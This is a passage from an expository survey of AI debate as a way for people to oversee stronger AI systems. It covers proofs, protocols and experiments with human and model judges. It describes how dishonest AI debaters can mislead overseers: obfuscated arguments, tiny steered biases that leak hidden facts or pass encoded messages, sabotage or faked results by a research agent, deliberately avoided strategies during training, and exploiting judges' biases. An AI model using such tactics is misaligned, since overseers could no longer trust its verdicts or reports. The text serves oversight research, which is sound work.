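All three remedies depend on the honest debater knowing where the fault is, or working it out from the opponent's answers. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater could only guess. In the interview, Barnes classed the problem among those that changes to the rules couldn't fix. That now looks too pessimistic, since later rules do protect some kinds of argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described the problem as an area of active research in 2025.

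### When the honest debater runs out of time

Sometimes the honest debater knows what is wrong but can't explain it before the debate ends. Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled this mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and the debaters take turns revealing one fact each. They always tell the truth, because the judge could check and punish a lie. The judge has the patience for only a fixed number of facts. The judge updates correctly on each one, except for ignoring that the debaters chose which facts to reveal.

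Kovařík and Carey then add pairs of facts in which one creates a serious problem for the correct answer and the other fixes it. Before the debate, the judge has no reason to worry about either. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's confidence in the correct answer drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, each fix consists of several facts. If each problem takes one turn to raise and three to answer, and each side has 12 turns, the honest debater can answer only four of the 12 problems.

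The engineer could face a similar problem. The adviser says, in one reassuring sentence, that a pressure gauge would reveal any failure of the cooling pump. To rebut this, the second AI has to explain that the gauge sits upstream of a valve that closes when the pump fails, and that the gauge then still shows normal pressure. By the time the second AI has explained this, the adviser has mentioned two more gauges.

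Some questions in the model are unfair to the honest debater even without distractions. If the correct answer is that ten particular facts all hold, the honest debater may have to reveal all ten, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. The honest debater can always lead the judge to the truth with ten turns per side, but with nine, the judge's final answer can be as wrong as the scale allows.

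Kovařík and Carey suggest that a simple warning sign is a large change in the outcome when the debaters swap speaking order. Swapping the order wouldn't obviously expose an obfuscated argument, since the honest debater can't point to the false step whether they speak first or second. Kovařík and Carey also consider a separate debate about whether someone is arguing fairly, but warn that this could be even harder to judge than the original question.

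### What debate can verify when the debaters have limits

The theoretical case for debate assumed that debaters could find any flaw in an argument, however large the argument was. Without that assumption, the guarantee is much weaker. Complexity theorists describe the strength of the guarantee using classes of questions. In each row of the table, the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work.

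| Method | Class | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The judge checks one written argument | NP | Those with a short proof |
| Debate between unlimited debaters | PSPACE | Those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory |
| The same, with cross-examination | NEXP | Those with a proof that may be exponentially long |
| Debate between debaters who can do only polynomial work | MA | Those with a short proof that a judge can check with the help of random choices and a small risk of error |

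MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it, tossing coins to decide what to check. MA differs from NP only in allowing coin tosses and a small risk of error, so with limited debaters nearly all of the theoretical gain disappears. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can essentially trust only what the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. But if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human checker go through them, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

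AI systems will certainly have limits of this kind, and these limits are likely to matter most for knowledge that comes from experience. A physicist can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check from start to finish. Similarly, an AI model might know that a rule of thumb works because the rule worked throughout its training. In principle, it could defend the rule in a debate by stating how well it did on each half of the training data and inviting its opponent to dispute either figure. In practice, as Barnes told Filan, neither debater would remember the individual results well enough to know which half to dispute.

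Barnes and Christiano identify two kinds of large argument that people can still trust. One is small enough for the available computing power to find even a single flaw. The other is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are false.

A checker who recognises any false step on seeing it would have to examine 973 of 1,024 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the only false one. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least a tenth of the steps are false, 29 random checks are enough. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since made this idea precise in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, showing that the amount of checking a debate needs depends on how easily errors in individual subclaims could overturn the conclusion.

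## Debate rules that limit the total effect of small errors

Long arguments almost always contain small errors. People disagree about borderline steps, and a debater can't predict exactly how they will judge each one. If a judge punished every small error, honest debaters would keep losing, so the rules have to allow some error at each step without letting the errors add up to a wrong verdict. Researchers have proved that several sets of rules achieve this. But the proofs only help with arguments in which small errors have a limited total effect, and a staged argument that needs every step is close to the worst case.

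### Disputing one step of a complete argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a method in which the first debater writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The second debater points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. An obfuscated argument can't succeed here because an honest opponent who can predict how people would judge each step has time to check them all.

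This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version drops that assumption. The example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to leave out any study with clear flaws in its methods, and sensible people may disagree about which flaws are clear. The debate handles each step like this:

1. The first debater states the probability that a person would say yes, for example a 75% chance that a person would call a certain study clearly flawed.
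2. The debaters draw a random number to decide whether the study counts as flawed. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither debater can steer it.
3. The second debater can accept the step or stop the debate and dispute the 75%.
4. If the second debater stops the debate, the judge puts this one question to many people. If close to 75% of them say yes, the first debater wins. Otherwise the second debater wins.
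5. If nobody stops the debate, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

The judge compares a disputed step with what people say about it, never with the previous step. The engineer had no such fixed benchmark when the alarm temperature rose one degree at a time.

### How much error the judge can allow

How close an estimate must be to 75% depends on the argument. Suppose people would say yes to each of the adviser's 20 steps 99% of the time, but the adviser reports 100%. If the conclusion needs all 20 steps, its true probability is 82%, so the one-point errors together produce an error of 18 percentage points. If the procedure instead picks one of the 20 questions at random and adopts the answer, the same errors change the result by only one point.

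Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this difference as a number $K$, the constant in a Lipschitz condition. If no step's probability changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K \times \varepsilon$. $K$ is 1 for the random pick and about 20 for the argument that needs every step.

The judge's tolerance shrinks as $K$ grows. The rules set $d = 150K$, rounded up, and the first debater loses if the stated probability differs from the judge's sample by $1/(4d)$ or more. For $K = 1$, $d$ is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A debater who said 75% would win if 74.9% of people said yes and lose if 74.8% did. The number of human judgements needed to settle the dispute is

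$$192 \times d^2 \times \ln 100 = 192 \times 22{,}500 \times 4.605 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}$$

For $K = 20$ the number is 400 times larger, at about eight billion, or roughly one judgement from everyone alive.

Nobody proposes to do this. The researchers chose the constants to make the proof work, and they tell readers to trust the different constants in the version they wrote for the proof checker Lean. But better constants alone wouldn't make such a tight tolerance practical, because an ordinary opinion poll with a margin of error of 1/600 would need about 350,000 people. A tolerance ten times looser would need only about 3,500. The theorem may leave room for a looser tolerance, because it allows the chance of a correct verdict to fall from two thirds to three fifths, while errors of $1/d$ at every step would change that chance by less than one percentage point.

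Looser tolerances wouldn't solve the problem of long chains, because the number of judgements grows with the square of $K$. The method saves work only if $K$ is well below the square root of the number of steps. For an argument of 10,000 steps, $K$ would have to be well below 100, but it is about 10,000 if the argument needs all its steps.

The other drawback is that the whole argument must be written out, and people may need a far longer version than the AI system does. If the AI's own argument has 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain, the full argument has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers explaining only the disputed step, which would cut the total to 2,000. But this brings back the obfuscated arguments problem, because a dishonest debater can include a wrong answer that neither side can find among the first 1,000 steps.

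### How little the judge has to read

A judge who never made mistakes could settle a debate by reading very little, so the extra work comes from uncertainty in human judgement. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits (single yes-or-no entries) such a judge has to read. Suppose an answer takes a million simple logical operations to work out. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to a result that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads about 20 bits to identify the disputed operation, since 2 to the 20th power is about a million, and three more for its result and two inputs, which makes about 23 in total. Doubling the number of operations adds one bit.

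A judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can provably settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE, the class that debate between unlimited debaters can handle, by adding a fixed hint for each question length. If the answer can depend on every one of a question's $n$ bits, the judge has to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. A judge who chooses at random which bits to read still needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$.

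The paper concludes that a question a million bits long takes only around 20 bits to settle, however hard it is. That figure is a minimum. By the paper's method, a calculation with a trillion operations would take 43 bits, which is still few.

The number of bits doesn't measure how much human judgement a debate needs, though. Most of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look, but "is this study clearly flawed?" also has a one-bit answer, and a person might need an afternoon to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open how the count changes when debaters have limits or when the judge has to consult human values. Their result shows that finding the right step to judge needn't take much of a person's time, but it doesn't show how hard that step is to judge.

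### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate again lets debaters explain only part of an argument, and tries to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 and published a corrected version in July 2026, after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

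1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states a probability for the answer. The prover gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the claim. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is always the exact opposite of the prover's.
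4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with more points at stake.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the cooling alarm is redundant and an honest prover says so, but the estimator gives the claim a 10% chance. The prover says that 10% is too low. If the estimator now gives the subclaims realistic probabilities that together imply a 95% chance for the original claim, the prover gains 0.85 of the points at stake. If the estimator keeps the subclaims' probabilities low to stay consistent, the prover picks the subclaim whose probability is furthest from the truth and continues. Eventually people judge a claim that the estimator rated unlikely and find it true. Because the stakes grow each round, the prover's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

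Now suppose the alarm is needed, and a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false. Neither debater knows which. The estimator says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, so the conclusion is false. These probabilities are consistent, but the prover can still pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low. The prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so the average gain is zero.

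Earlier forms of debate relied on the opponent to find the false step. In prover-estimator debate, the prover instead has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, so it can't benefit from a false step that nobody can locate.

### What the stability assumption demands

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can claim that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. It then denies a true conclusion while being wrong by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. With 100 subclaims, each error would be one percentage point, and the prover would gain almost nothing by exposing one.

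The proof therefore requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of error, the claim they support must have at most a $\rho \times \varepsilon$ chance of error, for some small number $\rho$. If the claim needs all $n$ subclaims, $\rho$ equals $n$, because the subclaims' chances of error can add up in full, which is a rule from probability logic.

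Many arguments have a much smaller $\rho$. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Dividing 66 by 17 gives a $\rho$ of about 4, so one percentage point of doubt about each study can create at most about four points of doubt about the conclusion, even if the errors come in clusters. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the conclusion, one mistake overturns it and $\rho$ is 50.

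The main theorem has two parts. For a debate with $L$ levels of subclaims,

$$\text{honest prover's payoff} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{L+1}}, \qquad \text{any prover's average payoff} \le \frac{P(\text{correct})}{\rho^{L+1}} + \eta$$

The first part means that an honest prover who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim can expect at least this payoff against any estimator on nearly all questions. The second part means that for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average payoff below a limit that depends on how often the prover is right. The small leftover term $\eta$ shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover who answers 80% of questions correctly can therefore earn about 80% of what an honest prover could, and does best by telling the truth.

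The second part holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. A true answer with only fragile arguments loses, as do false answers with fragile arguments.

With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096 of a point. By a further theorem, training will produce a prover who is right at least 95% of the time if it finds strategies that neither side can much improve on and if the assumptions nearly always hold. In this example, "nearly always" means that all but about one question in 410,000 must have a stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer.

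The estimator also needs a lot of computing power. The proven limit on its size grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per claim. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so "comparable effort" is true only if $q$ is tiny. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one.

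### Whether this should change anyone's mind

Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the method in the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes praised the technical work in the comments but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into subclaims.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why. He suggested that Barnes might always have known that obfuscation could only make a judge reject true answers, which would be news to most people, or might have thought the estimator in the proof was too inefficient to matter. Barnes replied that the problem had always been about rejecting true answers, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The original challenge was to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and Barnes didn't think the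 new rules solved the published physics examples.

Barnes seems right about the original challenge. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also fragile, so prover-estimator debate would reject most of them along with the obfuscated ones. But a policy of ignoring anything suspicious needs a definition of "suspicious", and stability provides an exact test. It also gives the prover a reason to look for a less fragile argument.

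How useful these rules are depends on how often true answers have sturdy arguments. Barnes thought it possible that they usually do, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have won if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Using the original, uncorrected definition of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving said that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence behind them. They also wondered whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent.

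Everyone in the exchange wanted experiments. Pfau suggested asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic wouldn't show whether the textbook uses the theorem. The debaters would have to argue about what a textbook would naturally do, and researchers could see whether stable arguments of this kind exist.

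### Letting the opponent object that an argument is too fragile

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the estimator's difficult job with an easier one. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates $\rho$ for this argument. If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that could do more to overturn the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one. A person judges the last subclaim.

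The opponent needs to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. In the example with 66 supporting studies out of 99, if the prover is lying that a majority of the studies support the claim, an opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. Over $L$ levels, the chance of exposing a lie is at least $1/\rho^L$.

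With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the lie, so about 3,100 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing it. By comparison, checking every claim at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each split would take 9.5 billion judgements.

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How much the debaters write out** | The whole argument | One path through it | One path through it |
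| **What the honest opponent must do** | Find a false step | Give probabilities that the prover can't fault | Work out how much depends on each subclaim |
| **What the guarantee covers** | Every question | The average over many questions | Every question |

The new rules should also make training easier, because an honest debater can follow the same plan whatever its opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best play may depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways.

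Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better if they use people only as a source of answers. Reliably finding a false claim takes a number of human judgements proportional to $\rho^L$. If every claim needs all 20 of its subclaims and the argument is three levels deep, that means checking about 8,000 claims, which is all of them. A better debate format therefore can't solve the problem for a staged argument that needs every step. The remaining options are to find a different argument, use what the debaters know about where mistakes are likely, or check every step.

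### Biases too small to change a verdict

Even if small errors can't change the verdict, a debater might use them for another purpose. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this possibility in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but the debater wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked about. It can win with true statements and still choose those that hint at neglect.

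The mathematical version uses doubly-efficient debate. The debater knows a hidden yes-or-no fact, and raises every probability it reports by $\Delta$ if the fact is true or lowers it by $\Delta$ if the fact is false. If $\Delta$ is less than $1/(16d)$, the debater's chance of winning changes by at most about 1.3 percentage points. For $K = 1$, the debater can bias every step by nearly 1/2,400 (0.04 percentage points) within this limit.

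One biased report reveals almost nothing. Over $T$ rounds, however, the biases all point the same way while the random variation partly cancels out. The information revealed therefore grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ until little about the fact remains hidden. At 1/2,400 per step, this takes on the order of six million rounds, which is very long for people but perhaps not for AI systems that produce millions of words. If the opponent stops the debate, the exact decimals of the disputed probability can reveal the fact at once.

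Holland and colleagues propose a check across rounds. Besides disputing a single step, the opponent can claim that the debater's last $W$ reports are biased in one direction. The judge samples human judgement on all $W$ steps and averages the signed differences between it and the reports, so that random errors cancel out. This can catch a steady bias of $1/(d\sqrt{W})$. For $K = 1$, a window of 256 steps can catch a bias of 1/2,400. A debater with that much bias throughout would win at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim would win at least 60%.

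With the constants in the proof, the check requires about 11 billion human judgements for a window of 256 steps, compared with 20 million for a single step. It also detects only a consistent bias in one direction. A debater could raise and lower its reports in a pattern that a reader knows how to decode, and the average would not reveal it. Holland and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

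The check is more promising against a debater who wants to influence the judge than against one who wants to pass a secret message, because influence probably requires leaning the same way most of the time. But the theorem measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether anyone would notice that information or be swayed by it.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

In all of these proofs, human judgement is the standard of truth. A debate gives roughly the verdict that people would reach if they could judge every step of the full argument. The debate is faster, but it would repeat any wrong answer that the full process would lead to.

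The rules can handle judges who make random mistakes. If people on average give the right probability for a claim about the second sensor, asking more of them brings the judge closer to it. But if people trust backup sensors too much, and 95% of them say the sensor is reliable enough when the evidence supports only 70%, a debater who reports 95% will win the dispute and one who reports 70% will lose it. Asking 20 million people only makes the judge more certain of the wrong figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask whether debate could still work if people were wrong about a limited set of questions.

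Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry in the comments on the prover-estimator post. If people tend to call negative-sounding claims improbable and positive-sounding ones probable, the prover can exploit this, because it writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue. The estimator could try to predict the biased human answers, but those answers may be inconsistent with each other, so the prover can catch the estimator contradicting either people or itself. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He replied that debate is a way to speed up a huge calculation, and that systematic bias can make the calculation unsafe even without the speedup.

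### A safety case with gaps

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show how much else a developer would have to establish in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company trains the agent with prover-estimator debate and would have to defend four claims:

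- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- Playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
- The agent stays about as accurate while the company uses it, because debate training continues.
- The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

The fourth claim limits the argument to an agent that works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the company resets the data centre. Being right nearly all the time isn't enough when one wrong answer could be catastrophic, as with the cooling alarm.

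The first claim could fail if the agent deliberately avoided trying certain winning strategies, so that training never rewarded them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The second claim requires stability, but they left the box for evidence of stability blank in the sketch. They don't think anyone could currently make a strong case along these lines, though they hope research will fill the gaps.

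Their sketch also makes it possible again for a debater to switch between two meanings of a word, because prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination and people judge only the claims at the bottom of the tree. Those claims could all be true while the whole argument is invalid.

Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. They think random mistakes should average out during training, so their worry is systematic error. They suggest choosing judges carefully, giving them better tools and perhaps letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. Adding more judges, as in a jury, helps less if they share a bias. Developers could measure bias by comparing people's verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but people who judge mathematics well may still misjudge research plans or backup sensors.

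## What happened when people and models judged arguments over several turns

The proofs about debate take human judgement as given, but experiments can show how judges behave when someone argues with them over several turns. There are now quite a few such experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026. In nearly all of them, the judge reads the disputed claim, and often gives a verdict on it, before the first argument arrives, which limits what they can show about staging. In such an experiment, the engineer would hear "the alarm can be switched off" first and the 20 steps afterwards. The results therefore show how far argument moves judges who already know its conclusion, but not whether hiding the conclusion makes a difference.

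### Beliefs recorded after every message

Most persuasion studies measure people's views only before and after a conversation, so they can't show when people changed their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their views after every message. Their analysis of timing covers 84 people who discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5. Each person first rated their agreement from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then sent four messages of at most 300 characters each, arguing against the side the person leaned towards. It was allowed to lie.

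An algorithm sorted the 84 people into two groups by how their answers changed over the turns. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about four points closer to GPT-5's side. The 40 in the other group moved by 44 points on average, mostly in the early turns, then drifted partway back and settled.

That doesn't look much like gradual persuasion. If a series of small steps had persuaded these people, one would expect them to move about 11 points per message, or to move a little at first and more later if each concession made the next one easier. The partial return also fits poorly with the idea that people become committed to what they have just said, because they moved partway back from a number they had entered a few minutes earlier.

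But GPT-5 wasn't trying to lead anyone gradually. The claim was on the screen before the conversation began, and GPT-5 was instructed to argue only for its assigned side. Someone who hears the whole position in the first message might well adjust their view mostly at that point. An adviser who started with claims that nobody disputes could produce a very different curve.

The researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, and it would have found two in almost any data. People who started out agreeing strongly were more likely to end up in the group that moved a lot, perhaps only because their ratings had more room to drop. GPT-5 also always argued against the person's opening answer, so anyone who began with a carelessly extreme number and then gave a more moderate one would look persuaded. A comparison group that chatted about an unrelated topic moved significantly less than people who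 discussed the claim they had rated, which counts against this last explanation, but the comparison group had only nine people.

Moore and colleagues add that answering the same question repeatedly may make people's answers steadier. The claim about social media also has no agreed right answer, so one can't tell whether the 40 people learned something or were misled.

### Language models under repeated pressure

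*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports a similar test of six language models. A model first answered a yes-or-no question about general knowledge, medical research or whether a piece of text was hateful. It then received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers asked the question again after each message, but left these checks out of the conversation. The models never saw their answers to the checks, so consistency with those answers can't explain the results.

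GPT-4o-mini was the most resistant, keeping a right answer through four persuasive messages on an average of 72% of questions. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, did so on 3.5%, and 82.5% of its changes came at the first message. A debater doesn't need to lead such a judge by small steps, since one message is usually enough to change its answer. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 kept a right answer on 49% of questions, and the 72-billion version on 33%.

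The researchers asked the models to report their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5. In conversations where a model eventually gave in, its confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell with each message before the verdict changed. An overseer who recorded only "yes" or "no" would have noticed nothing until the verdict changed.

Asking the models for their confidence also made them easier to persuade in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and cut GPT-4o-mini's resistance by almost 19 points on average. The two weakest models mostly became more resistant. The argument for having a judge put a number on every step is based on experiments with people, and it may not apply to model judges.

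All of the messages in this study argued for wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored 100% but been useless as the judge of a debate. After further training on examples where it had given in, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues report that it still answered most questions correctly before reading the messages, but this doesn't show that a good argument could still correct it.

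The study by Moore and colleagues also gives a reason for caution about replacing human judges with models that play the part of people. One of the six artificial persuaders only repeated "This proposition is true" (or "false") on every turn, which presumably isn't enough to persuade real people. It came second of the six when an ordinary language model played the person. When the model was given some extra information about how the person's beliefs fitted together, it came first, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

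### One adviser or two

The debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly hid a short story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a debater until its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judges became more accurate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. In all these experiments, the judges saw the question and the possible answers before the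 debate began.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges who already had opinions on the subject, unlike judges who have never read the story. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. They judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, either in three-round debates between two copies of GPT-4o or in consultancies with a single copy. The judges could ask questions in both formats. They recorded a verdict on the claim before hearing anything, so they too knew the conclusion from the start.

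With two advisers, the share of right verdicts rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%, which looks as if the single adviser had hardly any effect. In fact it had a large effect that mostly cancelled out:

| Single adviser's position | Judges who agreed with it before | Judges who agreed with it after |
|---|---|---|
| True (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| False (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

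These figures are derived from Rahman and colleagues' breakdown of who changed their mind. Judges' agreement with the adviser rose by more than 20 points whether it was right or wrong, so listening to it made them more likely to accept its conclusion but no better at telling true from false.

The truth had some advantage with individual judges. Of those who started out wrong and heard a right adviser, 75% switched to the right answer, while 51% of those who started out right and heard a wrong adviser gave up their answer. About as many judges were misled as corrected overall, because more of them started out right. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the adviser, since about 10% of judges who started out right abandoned their answer even when the adviser agreed with them.

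Judges with mainstream views were easier to mislead than sceptics. After hearing a wrong adviser, only 40% of the mainstream judges who had started out right were still right, compared with 61% of the sceptics. A second adviser made the mainstream judges less likely to be misled. They went from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people have only weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They recruited 507 people to judge one exchange each. Each judge first chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded some research into them and lost interest.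 Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge chose again.

Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though judges became more confident.

Chance could explain part of the debate result. Of the 92 judges, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. This group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. If the judges had simply guessed again, about half would have been right, so the figure could have risen to about 50% without any debate. With groups of this size, the final gap of about nine points between the two groups could also be chance.

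A separate group who watched the same kind of debate before discussing it together provides some supporting evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and guessing again would not have helped them. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but it makes a real benefit from debate more likely than the first group's result does alone.

Of the judges who saw a debate, 61% were right, but 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher were right. An overseer could use these confidence ratings to decide which verdicts to recheck. Confidence would presumably be a worse guide after consultancy.

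### Several judges together

Carro and colleagues also tried ways of combining judges. In some groups, two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In others, one person discussed it with two language models, each defending one of the statements. The researchers applied the two voting rules to answers they had already collected.

| How people reached the verdict | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
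|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The two votes gave the largest gains, and the only statistically significant ones in the table. The first two rows count group verdicts and the other two count individual ones, so the rows aren't directly comparable. A vote also exaggerates the majority view. Most judges were wrong before the debate and right after it, so voting made the starting figure look worse and the final figure look better.

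Discussing the debate for a few minutes barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They had apparently already learned what they could from the debate itself.

Discussion could make language models less accurate judges. The researchers gave each model judge a general belief about the topic, either true or false, and put the judges in panels of three or seven. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

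The panels mostly followed the majority. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When they had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. More troublingly, lone judges who held the true belief changed their answer more often than lone judges who held the false one (26% against 18%), although they had reported more confidence beforehand. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas, this difference reversed. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but going from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any of the rules.

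### When a model judges alone

Results for single model judges varied widely in the same study. Without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and it dropped by about as much after hearing one adviser. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models already had most of the facts. When a judge is already right 85% of the time, a debate has few errors to correct, and a skilled advocate for the wrong answer has many chances to mislead the judge. If this is right, we can learn little from these results about judges who face questions they can't answer, which is the situation oversight methods are for.

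Elasky and colleagues, whose model judges also saw the proposed answer from the start, looked more precisely at when debate helps. In the three pairings of models where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking once the critic had spoken, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize.

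That second failure is relevant to any judge who accepts steps one at a time. A critic is supposed to give the judge something to check, but here its presence seems to have made checking feel unnecessary.

The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the condition. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds tests on mathematics, says instead that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. Both descriptions fit the original five pairings.

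In the original experiments, a single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### Debaters trained to win

The debaters so far were ordinary models prompted to argue. Training them to win is a harder test, because training rewards any method that persuades the judge. When a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors or biases instead of by being right, researchers call it judge hacking.

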